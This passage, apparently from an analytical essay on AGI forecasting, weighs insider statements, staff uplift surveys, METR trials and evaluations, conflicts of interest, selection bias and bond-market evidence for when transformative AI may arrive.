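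These growth forecasts are hard to reconcile with how the panel ranked AI against past technologies. Experts gave AI an average 35% chance of mattering at least as much as agriculture by 2040, but most of them thought it very unlikely that growth would exceed 6% a decade later. They may believe that AI will change science, politics and daily life far more than it changes measured output. If so, a forecaster who uses a tenfold acceleration in growth as a proxy for transformative AI is predicting an event that most of the panel considers much less likely. But the panellists may also have answered each question without checking that their answers were consistent, as respondents to the AI Impacts surveys seem to have done with tasks and occupations.

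## Statements and measurements from inside AI companies

Most members of these panels can judge AI only by the models that companies have released. Staff at the leading companies use stronger models before release. They also know how large the next training runs will be and can see whether AI is changing how they do research, so they should be the first to notice if AI development is about to speed up.

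### What outsiders miss

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in spring 2026, scored surprisingly high on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which showed about six months' progress in three. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, tried to explain the jump that July in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* He pointed out that Anthropic's next model, two months later, had improved only at the usual rate. Mythos was rumoured to be about five times the size of its predecessor, so its size might have caused a single jump. Wiblin leaned towards that explanation but warned that two data points were too few to settle the matter.

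It was a sensible reading of the public evidence. But Anthropic's staff knew how large Mythos was, and between July and October they finished training three more models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes all three as unreleased in early November. METR had seen the three models' scores when it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Outsiders had expected a much smaller speed-up. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

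Outsiders have also typically overestimated the compute used to train Claude models, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese news site IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same point that day and concluded that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

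Misjudging how much compute a model took to train can distort a forecast. Someone who thinks a model took 10²⁷ FLOP when it took 10²⁶ will attribute gains to computing power that came from algorithms. If chips then become scarce, that person will expect a slowdown that may not happen.

Kaplan also compared models' final scores with their *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but they scored 130 and 140 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than the company's earlier model o1, yet it scored 137 to o1's 142.5. Reinforcement learning can improve a model greatly without changing its pretraining loss, so an outsider who saw only that loss would have ranked these models wrongly. Companies seldom publish such figures, but Kaplan did so while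 arguing against a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to use pretraining loss as a speed limit for the industry.

### What company leaders have forecast

Private knowledge would help outsiders most if insiders turned it into precise forecasts, but company leaders' public statements are usually imprecise. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls several from early 2025, when the first models that reason at length had greatly excited people inside the companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind discussed timelines again in January 2026, Amodei in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* and Hassabis at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

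| Who and when | Forecast | Milestone | Later statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | "We are now confident we know how to build AGI" | AGI, with no date | OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), early 2025 | Probably three to five years away | AGI, meaning a system with all the cognitive abilities people have | January 2026: a 50% chance by the end of the decade |
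| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), early 2025 | Quite likely in two to three years | A "country of geniuses in a data centre": a great many copies of a model that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields | January 2026: possibly only one to two years away, possibly much longer |
| Yann LeCun (then at Meta), October 2024 | Several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer | Human-level AI | Left Meta in late 2025 to found a company with a different approach to AI |
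| Andrej Karpathy (formerly of OpenAI), October 2025 | Another decade | AI agents that actually work | December 2025: agents are a "powerful alien tool" |

Altman's sentence sounds like a forecast but contains no date. The 2028 target has a date, but an AI that does research on AI could exist well before an AI that does nearly all cognitive work. Amodei's two statements cover the same period, from early 2027 to early 2028, so he had not pushed the date back after a year. Hassabis's original range runs from early 2028 to early 2030. None of these periods has ended, so the forecasts have not yet failed or succeeded.

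LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and had the same kind of access as the others. He has long argued that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence and that researchers need a different design. His range of dates overlaps with Hassabis's but extends much later.

Inside information can also make people expect AGI later. Companies had hoped that a model trained to reason about mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, would become equally good at messier work. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this mostly did not happen in 2025. The employee had considered such a transfer of skill one plausible route to very rapid progress and now expected AGI later than before.

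Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024, changed his mind in the other direction. In October 2025 he called AI agents "slop". Two months later he tried some new coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin attributes the wider change of mood that December to Claude Opus 4.5, a model that anyone could pay to use. Karpathy therefore didn't need secret information to change his view, though someone at Anthropic could have formed the same view earlier. He changed his mind about whether agents are useful for programming, a much narrower question than when AGI will arrive.

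Karpathy's case suggests that insiders have a head start of some months. That matters a great deal for a forecast about 2027 but very little for one about 2050, where insiders have to rely on the same historical comparisons as everyone else.

### Asking staff how much faster they work

Measurements from inside the companies could be more useful than their leaders' predictions. The coding uplift reported by Anthropic's staff had already risen from 1.25 to 4. In October 2026, staff who used the company's strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

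These surveys were small and informal. METR (2026) found that the ones for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, while the one for Mythos was a Slack poll of 130 people. The October figure also came from Slack polls. According to Infobae, METR considered that figure very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

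METR had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company used to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because later tests of the model supported it.

The question would be ambiguous even with a bigger sample. Suppose an engineer builds five small tools in a week with AI, and would have needed four weeks to build them alone. The engineer can truthfully report an uplift of 4. But without AI, the engineer would have built only the two tools that mattered, perhaps in a week and a half. The uplift in the value of the work is closer to 1.5.

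METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 to separate the two meanings. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. When asked about value, the median respondent said AI made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier and would make it 2.5 times as valuable a year later.

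Even these lower answers may be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any group. They may have been more careful because they knew how badly developers had misjudged AI's effect in METR's earlier experiment.

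### What happened in METR's trials

In that experiment, 16 experienced developers worked on open-source software projects they knew well. They listed the tasks they planned to do, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterward that AI had reduced the time by 20%.

The trial used AI tools from early 2025, so METR began another in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

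| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

The range from 1.04 to 1.2 that forecasters often cite comes from the two later results. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR still thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers were no longer willing to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back certain tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

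Withholding a few tasks can hide most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take five hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand but only two hours each with AI. All ten would take 80 hours without AI and 44 with it. If the developer submitted only the first eight, the trial would show no difference.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Time also became harder to measure, because developers often did something else while an agent worked. METR therefore treats its figures as very weak evidence of how much AI now helps.

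The two trials do not show that Anthropic's staff are wrong about their uplift, because the developers in the trials worked on different software with weaker models. But the first trial showed that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, and the second showed how hard it has become to measure the effect. A trial that takes AI away would be even harder to run at a company where almost nobody still codes by hand.

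Self-reports are still useful for some purposes, because staff can reliably say which jobs they now hand to AI and which they still do themselves. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers, who may judge the gains more impartially. It also wants to question the same people repeatedly to compare their predictions with their later reports.

### From more code to faster research

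Records of what staff produce avoid some of the problems with memory. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to work out how much faster research would go as a result. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI has no effect on the other half, a standard economic model gives

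research uplift = (increase in code)^½ = √8 ≈ 2.8.

Kwa finds an uplift between about 2.7 and 3.1, whether or not extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and planning experiments. If it can't, researchers will move their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding more than 20 times faster for them to produce eight times as much code. If it can, they will code nearly all day, and a fourfold speed-up is enough. The uplift is similar in both cases because the differences in coding speed and time spent coding largely cancel out.

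The estimate depends more on how valuable the extra code is. AI may write longer code for the same purpose, or staff may produce things they would not have bothered with before. In METR's first trial, developers who used AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task. Correcting for that lowers the estimated research uplift to about 2. Kwa's final estimate is 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree.

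In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt complains that nobody outside Anthropic knew what question employees had been asked to get the figure of 4. He defines uplift as how much faster every employee would have to work, in meetings as well as at the keyboard, to make up for losing AI. His guess for Mythos was about 1.55, whereas the staff poll suggested 4 and Kwa 2.5 for roughly the same people in the same few months.

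Greenblatt also provides a rough way to check such figures against the pace of progress. He assumes that a third of progress comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect, and that the rest depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. If uplift is *U*, the overall rate of progress is multiplied by

⅓ + ⅔ × *U*^0.55.

An uplift of 4 makes progress about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of 5.3. Anthropic had said that doubling it would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what it observed. Cotra estimates that it would take an uplift of 10.

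In October, staff reported an uplift of 12, and METR estimated that the pace of progress had about doubled. Greenblatt's formula implies that an uplift of 12 should have nearly tripled the pace, so the staff seem to have exaggerated, but Cotra's estimate implies that their answer was about right. Anthropic's figure of 40 looks too high on either view, unless its surveys measure something quite different from uplift. Until researchers agree on how to convert uplift into pace of progress, they can't tell how much staff exaggerate, even if they measure progress accurately.

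Research also depends on choosing what to try. Anthropic collected cases in which its researchers thought they had taken a wrong turn, and found that Mythos would have suggested a better direction in 64% of them. Wiblin notes that when researchers were happy with their choice, AI proposed something better only 20% of the time. The 20% figure is more informative about whether AI could replace researchers, since it is much easier to improve on a decision already known to be bad. AI models judged which direction was better.

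### Outside evaluators with inside access

A company can also let outsiders examine its private information, as Anthropic did with METR from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, staffing, code output and the efficiency of its algorithms. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have free use of the company's systems or its unreleased models.

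METR is more independent than Anthropic's staff, though it still relies on AI companies' cooperation. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it free access to their models.

Even with inside access, the estimate of acceleration remained imprecise. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR's conclusion that the pace had about doubled therefore rests partly on judgment and on evidence it could not publish.

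But access did reveal a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company stated in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

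The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a comparison no outsider could have made from the public report alone.

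The main limit was on what METR could publish. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. According to METR, much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing it might not have settled the disagreement, but other researchers could have interpreted it themselves.

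ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The argument is reasonable, but it applies most strongly to the evidence forecasters most need, because anything that explains why progress is accelerating could also help a competitor.

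The topic of an evaluation seems to affect how much a company will let evaluators publish. METR studied the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it marks in the text, the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

KSL reports that, separately from METR's 11-week study, Anthropic will embed outside evaluators in the company as part of what it calls its commitment to pacing the frontier. McCandlish argued in his statement that reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture and are better placed to draw attention to what they find. Other forecasters will benefit only if the evaluators can publish enough of their findings.

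## How interests and selection affect confidence

Insiders see AI's progress before others do, but many also own shares in the companies they describe. Most other forecasters have something to gain or lose too. An early forecast can help a company attract investors or a charity attract donors, while a late one can protect the reputation of a professor who has always doubted AI. Even a group of honest people with no money at stake can be overconfident because of who chose to join it.

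Suppose four people at an AI company all predict AGI by 2030. Anna privately expects it in 2040 but wants to impress investors. Ben believes the prediction, partly because his shares would make him rich if it came true, and he has never looked hard for reasons to doubt it. Carla applied for the job because she already believed it. David has no view of his own and repeats what his colleagues say.

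Anna deliberately overstates her forecast, and Ben's is a motivated belief. Carla's presence at the company is a selection effect, and David's forecast is copied. Each problem needs a different correction. Evidence that people mean what they say would resolve the doubt about Anna but not the doubts about the others. Carla would still say 2030 if she gave away her shares. David's forecast adds no information for someone who has already heard the other three.

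### What each group stands to gain

The same interest can lead one person to exaggerate deliberately and another to sincerely believe what suits them, so it makes sense to list interests first and then ask who joins each group and whom they copy.

| Group | Gains from early dates | Gains from late dates | Who joins | Whom they may copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders and staff | Investment, recruits | Less attention from regulators and courts | People who already expected a lot from AI | Colleagues and rival companies |
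| AI safety organisations | Donations, political influence | Credibility if AGI is slow to arrive | People who already worried about AGI | A small circle of researchers and bloggers |
| University researchers and critics | Grants and attention for the field | Vindication of past doubts | People who chose not to join AI companies | Others in their discipline |
| Rival research programmes | Little | Funding for their own approach | People who doubt the main approach | Fellow doubters |
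| Forecasters | Interest in their work | Less risk of a visible failure | On open websites, people interested in AI | Other published forecasts |
| Economists | Attention for new research | Continued demand for expertise in past technologies | People trained on slow-moving data | Colleagues who cite the same few cases |

Company leaders have reasons both to predict that transformative AI will arrive soon and to avoid saying so. A leader who publicly says they expect AI to outperform Nobel laureates within two years will interest investors, but may also prompt lawmakers to propose licences. If something goes wrong, the same statement could help a plaintiff argue that the company foresaw the danger. Some critics reply that strict rules would suit the leading companies, because smaller rivals could not afford to comply.

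Safety organisations have an interest in people thinking AGI is near and dangerous, because they then raise more money, though many of their researchers could earn much more at an AI company. Yann LeCun has an interest in the other direction. His new company is developing an alternative to language models, so it benefits if investors think language models will fall short.

Interests can also distort the measurements that forecasters use. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. The model Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the version the company released. A forecaster with no stake in either company could have extrapolated from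 both sets of scores in good faith.

### Evidence from stock analysts

Researchers have measured conflicts of interest much more carefully in finance than in AI. Many stock analysts work for banks that also earn fees from *underwriting*, or selling a company's new shares to the public. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, Michaely and Womack compared shares recommended by analysts whose own bank had recently underwritten them with shares recommended by unaffiliated analysts. The underwriters' picks did worse before, at the time of and after the recommendation. In *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?*, Agrawal and Chen (2008) used the revenues of analysts' employers to measure the size of each conflict, and found that analysts with larger conflicts gave more favourable recommendations.

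Those results don't show whether the analysts were lying, because banks may underwrite companies that their analysts sincerely admire. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?*, distinguished the two explanations by comparing analysts' recommendations to buy or sell a company's shares with their forecasts of its next earnings. An analyst who sincerely thinks too highly of the company will be too positive in both. An analyst who wants to please its managers will recommend the shares warmly but forecast slightly low earnings, so that the managers can beat the forecast.

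Among affiliated analysts, but not unaffiliated ones, those with the most positive recommendations made the most negative earnings forecasts. Affiliated analysts were also more likely to lower their forecasts just before the company announced its earnings. Malmendier and Shanthikumar concluded that deliberate distortion was widespread, although it varied greatly between analysts and the same individuals tended to keep doing it.

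Listeners can correct for a conflict if they know about it. Lin and McNichols (1998) found that share prices fell further when an underwriter's analyst said "hold" than when an unaffiliated analyst did, apparently because investors suspected that the underwriter's analyst meant "sell". It is less clear whether investors correct enough. Michaely and Womack concluded that investors did not recognise the full bias, while Lin and McNichols found no significant difference in returns after the announcements. In an earlier version of their study, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) found that large traders discounted analysts' recommendations but small traders followed them.

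A similar test for AI companies would compare what they tell audiences with opposite interests. Anthropic's public risk report gave the impression that AI speeds up its research less than the company privately estimated. That looks like caution towards regulators from a company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly expects astonishing progress. But according to Sarma and colleagues, Anthropic told the American government in March 2025 to expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, at least as early as the dates Amodei was giving the public. It was asking for policies, such as tighter controls on chip exports, that are easier to justify if powerful AI is near. So the evidence so far does not settle whether the company adjusts its timelines to its audience.

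Another comparison is construction, where cost estimates are often too low. Bent Flyvbjerg, whose cost data planners use to correct their budgets, argues that optimism is only part of the reason. He says planners who compete for public money also understate costs on purpose, which he calls *strategic misrepresentation*, because the projects that look best on paper get funded. His main evidence is that estimates for transport projects stayed too low, by similar amounts, for about 70 years, when honest forecasters should have learned from their mistakes. Other researchers still attribute the low estimates to honest error.

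Confidence can also rise without a financial conflict of interest. Philip Tetlock followed the predictions of nearly 300 political experts for about two decades and found that the experts the media consulted most were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. Editors prefer guests who make definite predictions to guests who hedge. This preference would make the best-known AI forecasters seem too confident, whether they expect AGI in two years or in a hundred.

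### Selection among AI experts

Selection can create a large bias even if nobody has a bad motive. Suppose 1,000 equally well-informed students are considering a career in AI. Half expect AGI within 20 years and half expect it later. Of the 500 who expect it soon, 150 go into AI, compared with 50 of the others. If nobody lies or changes their mind, a survey of the 200 who went into AI would find that 75% expect AGI within 20 years.

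The 800 who chose other careers are also biased, because only 350 of them (44%) expect AGI within 20 years. But they are only six points from the true average of 50%, while the AI researchers are 25 points away. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes the same argument about real researchers. Most people don't work on AI, so removing the optimists hardly changes the average view of the rest.

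AI Impacts looked for this effect in the MIRI dataset, a collection of public predictions about AI. People who worked specifically on AGI gave a median date about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, who expected human-level AI several decades sooner than people outside the field. AI Impacts treats these gaps as a rough upper limit on the bias, because greater knowledge of the subject might explain some or all of them. The samples were small, and Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire found a gap of only about a decade between AGI researchers and the other groups.

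The optimists also make more of the predictions. AI Impacts counted 41 statements since 2000 in the dataset, and AI and AGI researchers had made 29 of them. Four fifths of the surveys it had recorded targeted the same two groups.

People also choose when to mention a date. AI Impacts (2015) imagines ten authors who each write a book about life in 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, because it would affect everything else in the book. The others may never bring it up. Someone who collects predictions from the ten books will conclude that experts expect AI before 2050, even though half the authors do not.

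Selection can make general forecasters' dates earlier or later. People who already care about AI are more likely to forecast it on an open website, which probably makes the dates there earlier. But a general forecaster who comes to expect AGI soon may leave to work on AI full time, as Eli Lifland did. Those who remain will then look more sceptical as a group, even if none of them has changed their mind.

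### When many forecasts count as few

Averaging many forecasts relies on people making unrelated mistakes, so it works badly when they read the same blogs, attend the same conferences and use each other's models. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI companies and forecasting communities share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and every pair's errors have a correlation of *c*, their average is only as accurate as that of

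*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters count as 1.8 and a thousand count as 2.0. Adding more people from the same circle can never bring the number above two.

Nobody has measured the correlation for AGI forecasts, but some of the links are visible. One team in the 2022 tournament suggested deferring to Ajeya Cotra and to Metaculus. Cotra's own median also moved to an earlier date that year, largely because of further thought and discussion. Discussion can spread a good argument that each listener can check, so this isn't necessarily a bad sign. But it can also spread a conclusion without the argument for it, and an outsider who sees several forecasts move together can't easily tell which has happened.

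Sceptics also copy one another. The economists who expect AI to spread slowly often cite electricity and the personal computer, so a flaw in that comparison would affect all their forecasts.

### How far to discount an interested source

A listener who knows that a source has an interest should still weigh its statement by how much more likely the source would be to make it if it were true than if it were false.

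Suppose, for illustration, that a listener gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving soon, and that a company leader would say "soon" 90% of the time if that is true and 60% of the time if it is false. Out of 100 such situations, AGI is near in 20, and the leader says so in 18 of them. The leader also says "soon" in 48 of the 80 situations where AGI is not near. The statement is therefore correct in 18 cases out of 66, so hearing it raises the listener's belief only from 20% to 27%.

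If the leader declines to say "soon", the listener learns much more. The leader declines in only two of the 20 cases in which AGI is near and in 32 of the other 80, so the listener's estimate of the chance that AGI is near should fall from 20% to 2/34, or about 6%. Investors seem to have reasoned this way about an underwriter's "hold" recommendation.

Acts can be better evidence than words because they involve giving something up. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near, and that a leader would make some large sacrifice with a probability of 0.5 if it is near and 0.1 if it is not. Out of 100 such cases, the leader makes the sacrifice in ten of the 20 where AGI is near and in eight of the 80 where it is not. Seeing the sacrifice therefore raises the listener's belief from 20% to about 56%, or ten cases out of 18.

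But those figures assume that the leader's beliefs depend on whether AGI is really near. Selection weakens that link. If companies attract people who would expect AGI soon in either case, the leader might say "soon" with probability 0.9 whether or not AGI is near, and the statement would provide no evidence. The sacrifice would also be much weaker evidence. If a sincere believer would make it with probability 0.5 when AGI is near and 0.4 when it is not, the listener's probability that AGI is near rises only to 24%.

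### People who gave up money

Some people have left AI companies at a cost to themselves and still expect AGI soon. The New York Times reported in 2024 that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. He kept the shares because OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported it, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

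This is good evidence that Kokotajlo was not overstating his beliefs to raise the value of his shares. It also makes it less likely that the shares biased his beliefs, since he kept his early dates after the incentive had gone. It doesn't remove the selection effect, because he expected rapid progress before he joined OpenAI. He also has a new interest, since his forecasting group has more influence when people think AGI is near.

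In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Like most such resignations, his is better evidence of how worried he is than of when he expects transformative AI to arrive. Someone can leave because a company seems reckless without expecting transformative AI unusually soon.

The people who resign in public are also a selected group. An engineer who decides that AGI is 40 years away and takes a job at a bank is unlikely to write an open letter about it. Even among the well-known leavers, Karpathy and LeCun have been more sceptical than Kokotajlo. To measure the effect of having a financial stake, a researcher would have to survey everyone who left the leading companies in a given year and compare their forecasts before and after they sold their shares.

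### Data centres and a delayed training run

The most costly act is spending on data centres. Sarma and colleagues put the AI infrastructure investment of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion a year in 2025. The most ambitious AI project of the 1980s, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. Companies would not spend hundreds of billions of dollars for publicity alone.

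The spending is still weak evidence for any particular date. A company that fears losing to a rival may reasonably invest even if it thinks AGI is unlikely. Suppose it would lose $1 trillion in value if a rival built AGI first, and could prevent that loss by spending $100 billion. The investment is worth making if the chance of the loss is above 10%. Sarma and colleagues add that these companies have few comparably attractive uses for so much money.

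They also point out a circularity. The companies that invest the most often make the boldest forecasts, and they use those forecasts to justify the investment. Outsiders who then treat the investment as independent support for the forecasts are counting the same opinion twice.

Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about chips, but the semiconductor industry came to use it as a timetable, and Gordon Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". If forecasts of early AGI attract money and talented researchers, AGI may arrive sooner. This doesn't excuse exaggeration, since money doesn't guarantee that researchers will solve the remaining problems.

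Delaying a model may reveal more about a company's beliefs than spending investors' money does. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Six weeks is a meaningful loss in a close race, and a company that thought its models were harmless would have little reason to accept it.

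However, smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic may also benefit if regulators and customers trust it more. A developer that worried only about hackers stealing today's models would have the same reason to improve its security. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic takes near-term danger seriously, but weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

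### What interest rates imply

Bond prices combine the views of many investors who lose money when they are wrong, most of whom don't work in AI. In a 2023 forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used *real interest rates* (rates minus expected inflation) to argue that these investors did not expect transformative AI for decades. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which pushes real rates up. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Real rates should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to go well or badly. Real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low at the time, so either transformative AI was far away or investors were badly mistaken.

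The paper that grew out of the post, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), starts from a standard equation:

*r* = *ρ* + *g* / *σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. *ρ* measures how much people prefer to have things sooner, and it rises if they think they may not survive. *σ* measures how willing they are to let consumption vary over time. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, consumption growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Economists disagree about *σ*, but even at 2, near the top of the usual range, 30% growth would give a rate of 16%.

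Chow and colleagues also found that expected growth and real interest rates move together, using professional forecasts from 89 countries and inflation-linked bonds. Forecasters did not expect growth near 30% in any of those countries, so the evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size. Chow and colleagues consider share prices a worse guide than interest rates, because faster growth would raise companies' future profits but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today.

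A long-term bond's yield reflects an average over many years and possible futures, so it would rise much less than the equation alone suggests. If investors expected growth to stay at 1%, they would pay 82 cents for a ten-year bond that pays one inflation-adjusted dollar at the end. If they were certain that growth would jump to 30% for the last two years, they would pay only 46 cents. If they gave the jump a 20% chance, they would pay about 75 cents, the weighted average of those two prices. The table converts these prices into yields.

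| Chance of 30% growth in the last two years | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 7.8% |

On 19 November 2026 the American government sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.903%, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026), an article on the German site Aktiencheck. That was up from 2.438% in July. Nominal long-term rates had also risen. The 30-year Treasury yield on 23 November was about 0.6 percentage points higher than a year earlier, though down from a peak of 5.664% in October, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026).

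On a naive reading, the auction result matches a 20% chance of explosive growth beginning in late 2034, but it matches a 0% chance equally well if the real rate would have been 2.9% without AI. The auction yield was last higher in July 2002, at 3.099%, when hardly any investors were thinking about AGI. The German article instead mentions high inflation and an expected rate rise by the central bank. An error of half a percentage point in the assumed normal rate changes the implied probability by about ten percentage points.

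Economists have tried to isolate the effect of AI by looking at how yields move around AI news. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these releases, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The falls were concentrated around releases after which the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier, whereas the simple theory predicts that yields would rise.

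Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, applied a similar method to the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up the changes in the three days around each AI release and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits accounted for only about a fifth of the rise, and news about monetary policy for none of it. They call the rest a puzzle. Their method would miss any expectations about AI that investors formed gradually between releases.

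Andrews and Farboodi think the falls show that investors take transformative AI seriously, because investors revalued bonds that have no direct connection with AI. But Andrews and Farboodi can't tell what investors concluded. On the simplest model, the average release led investors to lower either their expectation of consumption growth, by about 0.05 points a year, or their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 points. It seems odd that good news about AI would do either.

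Other explanations allow investors to be optimistic. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* presents an argument by Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author that faster growth would improve public finances, making government bonds safer and lowering their yields. Investors may also worry about losing out from AI. In the example above, suppose they see a 20% chance of explosive growth and a 20% chance of being 30% poorer than they would have been without AI. A safe dollar is very valuable to someone who has become poorer, so the second possibility almost exactly cancels the first one's effect on the yield, which returns to 2.0%.

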